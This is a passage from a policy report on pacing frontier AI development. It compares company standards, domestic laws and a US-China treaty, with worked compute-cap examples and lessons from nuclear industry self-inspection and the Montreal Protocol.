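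*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Ten days later, after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Trump reportedly told Fox News that both leaders wanted AI regulations, but at the Shenzhen summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

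The incident channel would be the most practical of these steps, and the attack on Hugging Face shows why it could be needed. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Triolo says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. The United States still has no federal law requiring such reports. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

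### China's proposals and the role of the United Nations

China wants the United Nations to have a central role in AI governance. Its foreign ministry called its AI talks with Washington an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025 and formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, in July 2026. In a speech that month, Xi promoted open-source AI and cooperation with developing countries, according to ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*.

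These proposals are mainly about sharing AI and having a say in its rules, and do not address American calls for pacing. In July Chinese commentators said Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, which suggests that they would see a proposed slowdown as a tactic. But China's government has the power to slow its companies. In ChinaTalk's July discussion, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recalled that Chinese companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators worked out an approval system. Most of the testing under that system still concerns political content, although Sheehan thinks the system could also deal with hacking.

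In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments. The panel could give governments a common view of the risks, which would help if disagreement about *C* is preventing a deal. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can order anyone to stop training. The Security Council can impose binding measures, but the United States and China can each veto them, so the UN could more easily confirm an agreement between the two than replace one.

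If the United States and China slowed down together, other countries would matter more, although their developers would need time to catch up. Models with freely available weights could spread dangerous abilities much sooner. If a Chinese company released the weights of a model with Mythos's hacking skills in February 2027, anyone with enough chips could run it, even if the United States were still far ahead. An American slowdown would delay such a model only to the extent that its developer relied on American work, so governments would need to strengthen their defences in the meantime.

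### Slowing within the lead or negotiating for more time

Amodei would slow down at home while using chip controls and better security to hold the lead. The gap estimates support this for a delay of some months. But he hopes for an extra year or two of alignment work, which is longer than the present lead of about seven to nine months. If American companies stopped all drafting, the lead might grow to 13 to 15 months, just enough for one extra year. Using all of it would leave the countries level at the most dangerous moment. In the KU Leuven model, both countries then race if the harm from losing control is low, and each fears betrayal if the harm is moderate.

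The AI Futures Project expects alignment to take more time than any lead over China could provide, so it considers a treaty with China necessary. It would want one even if China were two years behind. If a few months of research proved to be enough for alignment, Amodei's plan could work without a treaty.

Both could start with a slowdown of a few months, which the United States could make without losing its lead. It could use those months for talks with China, including about what concessions on chips China would want in return. If the talks failed, the United States would have to speed up again before it lost its whole lead, so it would need to decide at the start how much of the lead it was willing to give up.

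## Combining company standards, laws and treaties

A slowdown of a few months needs the cooperation of American companies or a law that binds them, and a longer one probably needs a treaty with China. Company standards, laws and treaties have different weaknesses.

| | Pause treaty | Industry standards | Government rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of adoption | Usually years | Days to months | One to five years for the main laws so far |
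| Coverage | Every developer in the countries that join | Companies that volunteer | Every company in the jurisdiction that meets the threshold |
| Checking | Inspectors, satellites and intelligence services | The company, or an auditor it hires | A regulator that can demand records and question staff |
| Penalty | Sanctions, and the loss of the other side's restraint | Bad publicity, lost staff or customers | Fines, court orders, a blocked release or training run |
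| Reversibility | A country can usually withdraw after giving notice | A company can rewrite its policy overnight | Repeal takes another law, but an agency can change thresholds sooner |
| Main way of failing | A major power stays out or cheats | Companies drop promises that become expensive | The law comes too late, or companies capture the regulator |

Most people who want a slowdown would use more than one of these forms, but they disagree about which should come first.

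### Where to start

The plan Amodei published in September involves more parties at each step. First, each frontier company admits outside evaluators. Next, the frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, notes that the first step needs no coordination between competitors.

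The second step does need coordination. In the law firm's example, a model that could exploit software flaws on its own at a certain rate would need specified alignment certificates before its developer could continue. Amodei asked for government mediation or a waiver because of the antitrust risk.

Amodei doesn't insist on taking the steps in strict order, and the second step has changed since September. It began as coordination between companies with government support. In November he described it as democratic governments and industry governing the pace together, and most of his new essay is about legislation. His condition for the third step is that the United States should keep its export controls while it talks to China.

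Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that risks this large don't stop at a coalition's borders. It calls for the UN General Assembly to start work on verification before the next major leap in capability, and for the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks to help set the standards. Those states have a fair claim to be heard, but the General Assembly cannot bind the United States or China, and the next leap may be only months away. China's first reaction to Amodei's plan was also discouraging. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that a foreign ministry spokesman accused American companies of "fearmongering" and said China had no plans to slow down. But the head of China's state security ministry warned of AI's cyber threats at about the same time, so negotiators have at least one shared concern to start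 from.

The AI Futures Project also recommended starting at home in August, although its own scenario, *AI 2040*, puts the international deal before serious domestic regulation. It gave two main reasons:

- The US government could require companies to slow down now, with little preparation.
- Slower American progress would slow China as well, by leaving its companies less to copy or steal.

The group suggested that the US government could also adjust its domestic limit on risk in response to China, tightening it if China adopted similar regulation and relaxing it if China accelerated.

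By December the group wanted to begin with a full pause. In its August plan, a pause was a stopgap until regulators had rules under which training could resume. Lifland now also wants a pause as a first step in diplomacy, because he thinks a promise to stop later would be less convincing. His colleague Westover adds that a pause at some future danger point might surprise governments and leave them too little time to negotiate.

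This order requires the greatest political sacrifice first, from a president who has rejected any slowdown. In March, Leicht called pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics" in *Threading the Needle*, his newsletter on AI policy. Even a president who accepted the case for a pause would have to defend its drawbacks at home before China had offered anything in return. Amodei's order has the opposite weakness, because it starts with what companies will readily accept and they could stop there.

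IFP recommends building verification tools before deciding whether to slow AI development. A consortium led jointly by CAISI and industry would develop ways to verify what AI chips are doing, and philanthropists would pay for prize competitions. Meanwhile, the United States would use its existing dialogue with China to draft guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare verification measures. IFP's reasoning is partly that if a serious accident happened before anyone had prepared, political pressure from the public might force a crude response, such as a broad ban on data centres.

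Preparation is compatible with all the other plans, because engineers can build verification tools while legislators draft a bill. The dispute is over whether the first limit should wait for those tools. IFP itself notes that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028. If building the tools takes three years from January 2027, they will be ready in 2030. Anyone who believes that forecast therefore needs a cruder limit in the meantime, such as a waiting period, while someone who expects automation in the late 2030s can reasonably wait for the tools.

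### One limit as a promise, a law and a treaty

Suppose a company with a million chips promises to spend no more than 20% of its compute on making models more capable. At first this research compute cap binds only that company, and evaluators check its compute log with its permission. If it breaks the promise, it loses some trust, and shareholders might sue if it had misled them about the cap. But it can avoid both by announcing that it has dropped the cap. Its directors might even feel obliged to drop it because of their duties to shareholders, which Holland & Knight lists among the legal risks of pacing.

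If Congress made the cap law, the cap would also bind American rivals that had refused to make the promise. The regulator would have to check companies that didn't want the rule, so it would need purchase records, power readings and staff interviews as well as the logs. The AI Futures Project thinks protected whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh.

The penalties would have to be very harsh. Suppose the company secretly moves another 100,000 chips to research for a year. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, this uses 100,000 × 8,760 × $3, or about $2.6 billion of compute. If the research is worth twice that to the company, it gains $2.6 billion by cheating. With a 50% chance of being caught, it would expect to lose money only if the fine were above about $5.3 billion. The minimum fine in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill is $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. A regulator could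 instead make the company leave several chips idle for each one it misused.

A treaty would bring in Chinese developers and make both governments responsible for their own companies. Since rival inspectors could hardly judge the purpose of each computing job, negotiators would probably have to replace the percentage with something easier to count, such as the number of chips at declared research sites. Inspectors would then have to confirm that all other chips run only existing models, and the tools for doing this are still immature.

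The treaty would also have to settle how much compute each side may keep. By one estimate, leading American companies have 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. Suppose the American companies have 1.6 million chips and the Chinese companies have 100,000.

| Rule | American research chips | Chinese research chips |
|---|---|---|
| Each side may use 20% of its chips | 320,000 | 20,000 |
| Each side may use 20,000 chips | 20,000 | 20,000 |

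The first rule would preserve the American advantage, and the second would remove it. The naval powers faced a similar problem in 1922, when they fixed the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3. Many Japanese officers resented the lower figure, and Japan left the system in 1936. Both countries might sign an agreement with a ratio between the two rows, but China could come to resent it as its chip industry grew.

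If one country broke the treaty, the other would resume research at full speed and might impose sanctions, but it could not get back the months it had given up. A treaty therefore needs faster detection of violations than a domestic law, under which a court can still punish a company years later.

### What the forms can do for one another

Companies can test methods before legislators make them compulsory. Diario TI reports that Amodei presents Anthropic's recent measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. The measures are therefore weak promises, but they can still provide useful information. During the 14-day waiting period, for example, Anthropic could count how often its researchers claim the exemption for safety work and how many of those claims are doubtful. The trial will be much more useful if Anthropic publishes those numbers, because a regulator drafting a 60-day rule would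 want them.

A law can protect careful companies from being undercut. In September, Amodei wrote that regulation "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", in a passage quoted by The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. A heavy enough penalty would remove the doubt about whether rivals will cooperate, which drives the assurance game.

Legal duties would also bind companies that support safety measures in general but skip one when it suits them. White reports that Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but because submission was voluntary, it could have declined without any.

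The government could ease the antitrust problem without a new law by issuing guidance on which kinds of safety coordination it would allow. Anthropic has asked regulators for such guidance, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). The guidance could cover joint safety research by companies that still set their own release dates. Holland & Knight thinks a court would view that arrangement very differently from a joint decision to slow down. Guidance would also be less open to abuse than the exemption that Hanley and Rao (2026) call "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

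Domestic inspections would prepare for international ones. An agency that had enforced a compute cap for two years would know how often its auditors misclassify jobs and how companies try to cheat. It would also have trained staff and a reliable register of American chips. The American and Chinese governments could then argue about a working procedure instead of a design on paper, though Chinese negotiators would not take the agency's findings on trust. China would need to build a similar agency, because the experience would be of little use to a treaty if only one side had it.

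### How a combination could fail

Voluntary measures may make legislators think the problem is under control. Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the AI industry cannot restrain itself, because Amodei's moral concerns conflict with his financial interests. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's initial public offering. He also rejects the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, who are effective only because the government can punish banks severely. The White House Accord carries the same risk of reassuring legislators, since a president who dislikes regulation can cite it whenever Congress proposes a law.

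Amodei agrees with part of this, according to Diario TI's summary. He says self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that failed to comply could endanger the public, and he wants compulsory rules like those for aircraft and medicines. Companies that already pay for evaluators also have a selfish reason to want their rivals to pay. A pledge can therefore lead to a law or help to prevent one, depending largely on what its signatories do afterwards. They will soon have a chance to support a binding bill or lobby against it in the new Congress.

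Certification could do more direct harm by giving dangerous work official approval, which Westover calls "safetywashing". He adds that blocking only releases would encourage companies to keep strong models to themselves, leaving the public less aware of what AI can do. Certification is also more likely to be lenient when a company pays its evaluator, because the evaluator has a strong reason not to upset a large client. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years.

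The best protection is to let a certificate add restrictions but never remove them. A company with an excellent safety report would still be subject to a compute cap and liable for damage. However, this gives up the main attraction of safety cases, that safer companies are allowed to move faster. That seems worthwhile until risk assessment improves, when legislators could relax the rule.

Combining standards, laws and treaties can also turn a minimum requirement into a maximum. Federal preemption would do this by preventing states from setting stricter rules. A weak treaty could have a similar effect informally, because companies would argue that stricter national rules put them at a disadvantage abroad. A clause allowing states and countries to go further would stop courts from striking down stricter rules, but companies could still lobby against them.

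A country that slows AI development before a treaty may have less to offer in negotiations. Anthropic has argued that the United States is most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it keeps its advantage in compute. Westover reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, since he thinks restraint that requires sacrifice makes an offer believable.

The two claims partly concern different assets. A cap on research uses up American companies' lead in models but leaves them their chips. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* identifies the narrow supply chain for chips as a significant source of leverage. The United States could slow its research and still threaten to speed up again. To limit the loss, it could slow down in stages. With a lead of eight months, for example, it might give up two months and offer to give up more only if China accepted a matching limit. This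 would send a weaker signal than a full pause but leave more to bargain with.

Finally, few people can evaluate a frontier model or design a monitoring system, and companies, regulators and treaty negotiators would compete to hire them if all three forms were pursued at once. It is better to begin with work that every form needs than to leave the treaty until later. Reliable compute accounts would help an evaluator, a regulator and an arms inspector, whereas a new UN body to certify models would have little to do until the main powers had agreed on something. Someone could argue for delaying the treaty if they share the view of the essay on restraint, which is fairly pessimistic about domestic regulation and more so about international agreement.

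### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

American nuclear power is a well-studied case of industry standards working alongside government rules. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, continued to license plants and could shut them down.

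INPO sends teams of specialists, including staff from other companies' plants, to inspect each site about every two years. It grades the plant, and the chief executives learn how their plants compare with everyone else's. A poor grade can raise the company's insurance costs. INPO keeps its reports from the public so that staff will speak openly.

The political scientist Joseph Rees studied the system in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). His title refers to the industry's main motive. Another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against every plant, so each company had reason to care how the others ran theirs. Rees found that INPO had brought real improvements but relied on the NRC. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO criticised the management for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.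 INPO then sent the company's board a damning assessment, and its top executives soon left.

Emergency shutdowns at American reactors fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one in the mid-1990s. The decline can't all be attributed to INPO, because the NRC tightened its own rules over the same period. But a comparison with the chemical industry suggests that INPO's inspections mattered. After the Bhopal gas disaster of 1984, American chemical companies adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which at first had no outside inspections and no real penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found that its members cut their pollution more slowly than similar non-members. Chemical plants also had a government regulator, so having one was not enough to make a weak industry programme work.

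The nuclear industry's experience supports using embedded evaluators in AI, but only with frequent inspections, consequences for poor results and a regulator that can stop the work. The United States has no such regulator for frontier AI. Self-policing is also harder for AI companies than it was for nuclear operators. In the 1980s, nuclear operators were mostly local monopolies, so they could show one another their methods without losing customers. OpenAI would be unlikely to let Anthropic's engineers inspect its training runs. Safer nuclear plants also broke down less and sold more electricity, whereas an AI company that slows down for safety may lose its market. But AI companies, like nuclear operators, have reason to fear one another's accidents, because an accident at one company could bring harsh rules for all of them.

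### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. It is a rare case in which national rules, industry decisions and a treaty reinforced one another.

The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. By the mid-1980s a lawsuit had put pressure on its environmental regulator to decide on further limits. American producers had opposed regulation, but in 1986 they came out in favour of an international limit, partly because a national rule would have bound them but not their foreign competitors. The following year, governments agreed by treaty to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. Governments tightened the treaty in 1990 and again in 1992, when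 they brought the end of production in rich countries forward to 1996.

This history supports starting with domestic rules. The prospect of a national law gave powerful companies a reason to support a treaty. The first agreement was modest, but it became strict as the science and the substitutes improved. The treaty also explicitly allows countries to adopt stricter rules of their own, and its requirements did not become the maximum.

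Governments used both pressure and help to bring other countries into the Montreal Protocol. Members had to stop trading CFCs with countries outside the treaty. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that this changed the incentives, because once enough countries had joined, staying out meant losing access to most of the market. Developing countries also got an extra ten years to comply and a fund to help pay for the change. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty. Members of an AI treaty could copy both methods by selling chips only to each other and sharing access to approved models. The more chips China could make for itself, the less pressure the chip restrictions would put on it to join.

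The Montreal Protocol was a much easier bargain for the leading country than an agreement to slow AI would be. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, cites official American estimates in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $1.4 trillion, mainly from fewer cases of skin cancer, even if no other country acted. On those figures, the United States should have cut CFCs whatever others did, so its government was in neither an assurance game nor a prisoner's dilemma. A country that slows AI alone may lose its lead, and nobody has comparable figures for what it would gain. CFCs also had little military value, and chemical companies could sell substitutes for them. AI companies could sell more access to their existing models, but these would not replace the more capable ones they gave up.

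CFCs mix into the atmosphere, so scientists can detect emissions from a few measuring stations around the world, even when the factory responsible is hidden. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. In 2019 another team traced around half of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. An AI treaty could copy the Montreal Protocol's trade rules and gradual tightening, but it would need its own way of finding out who had broken it, because a secret training run leaves no such trace.
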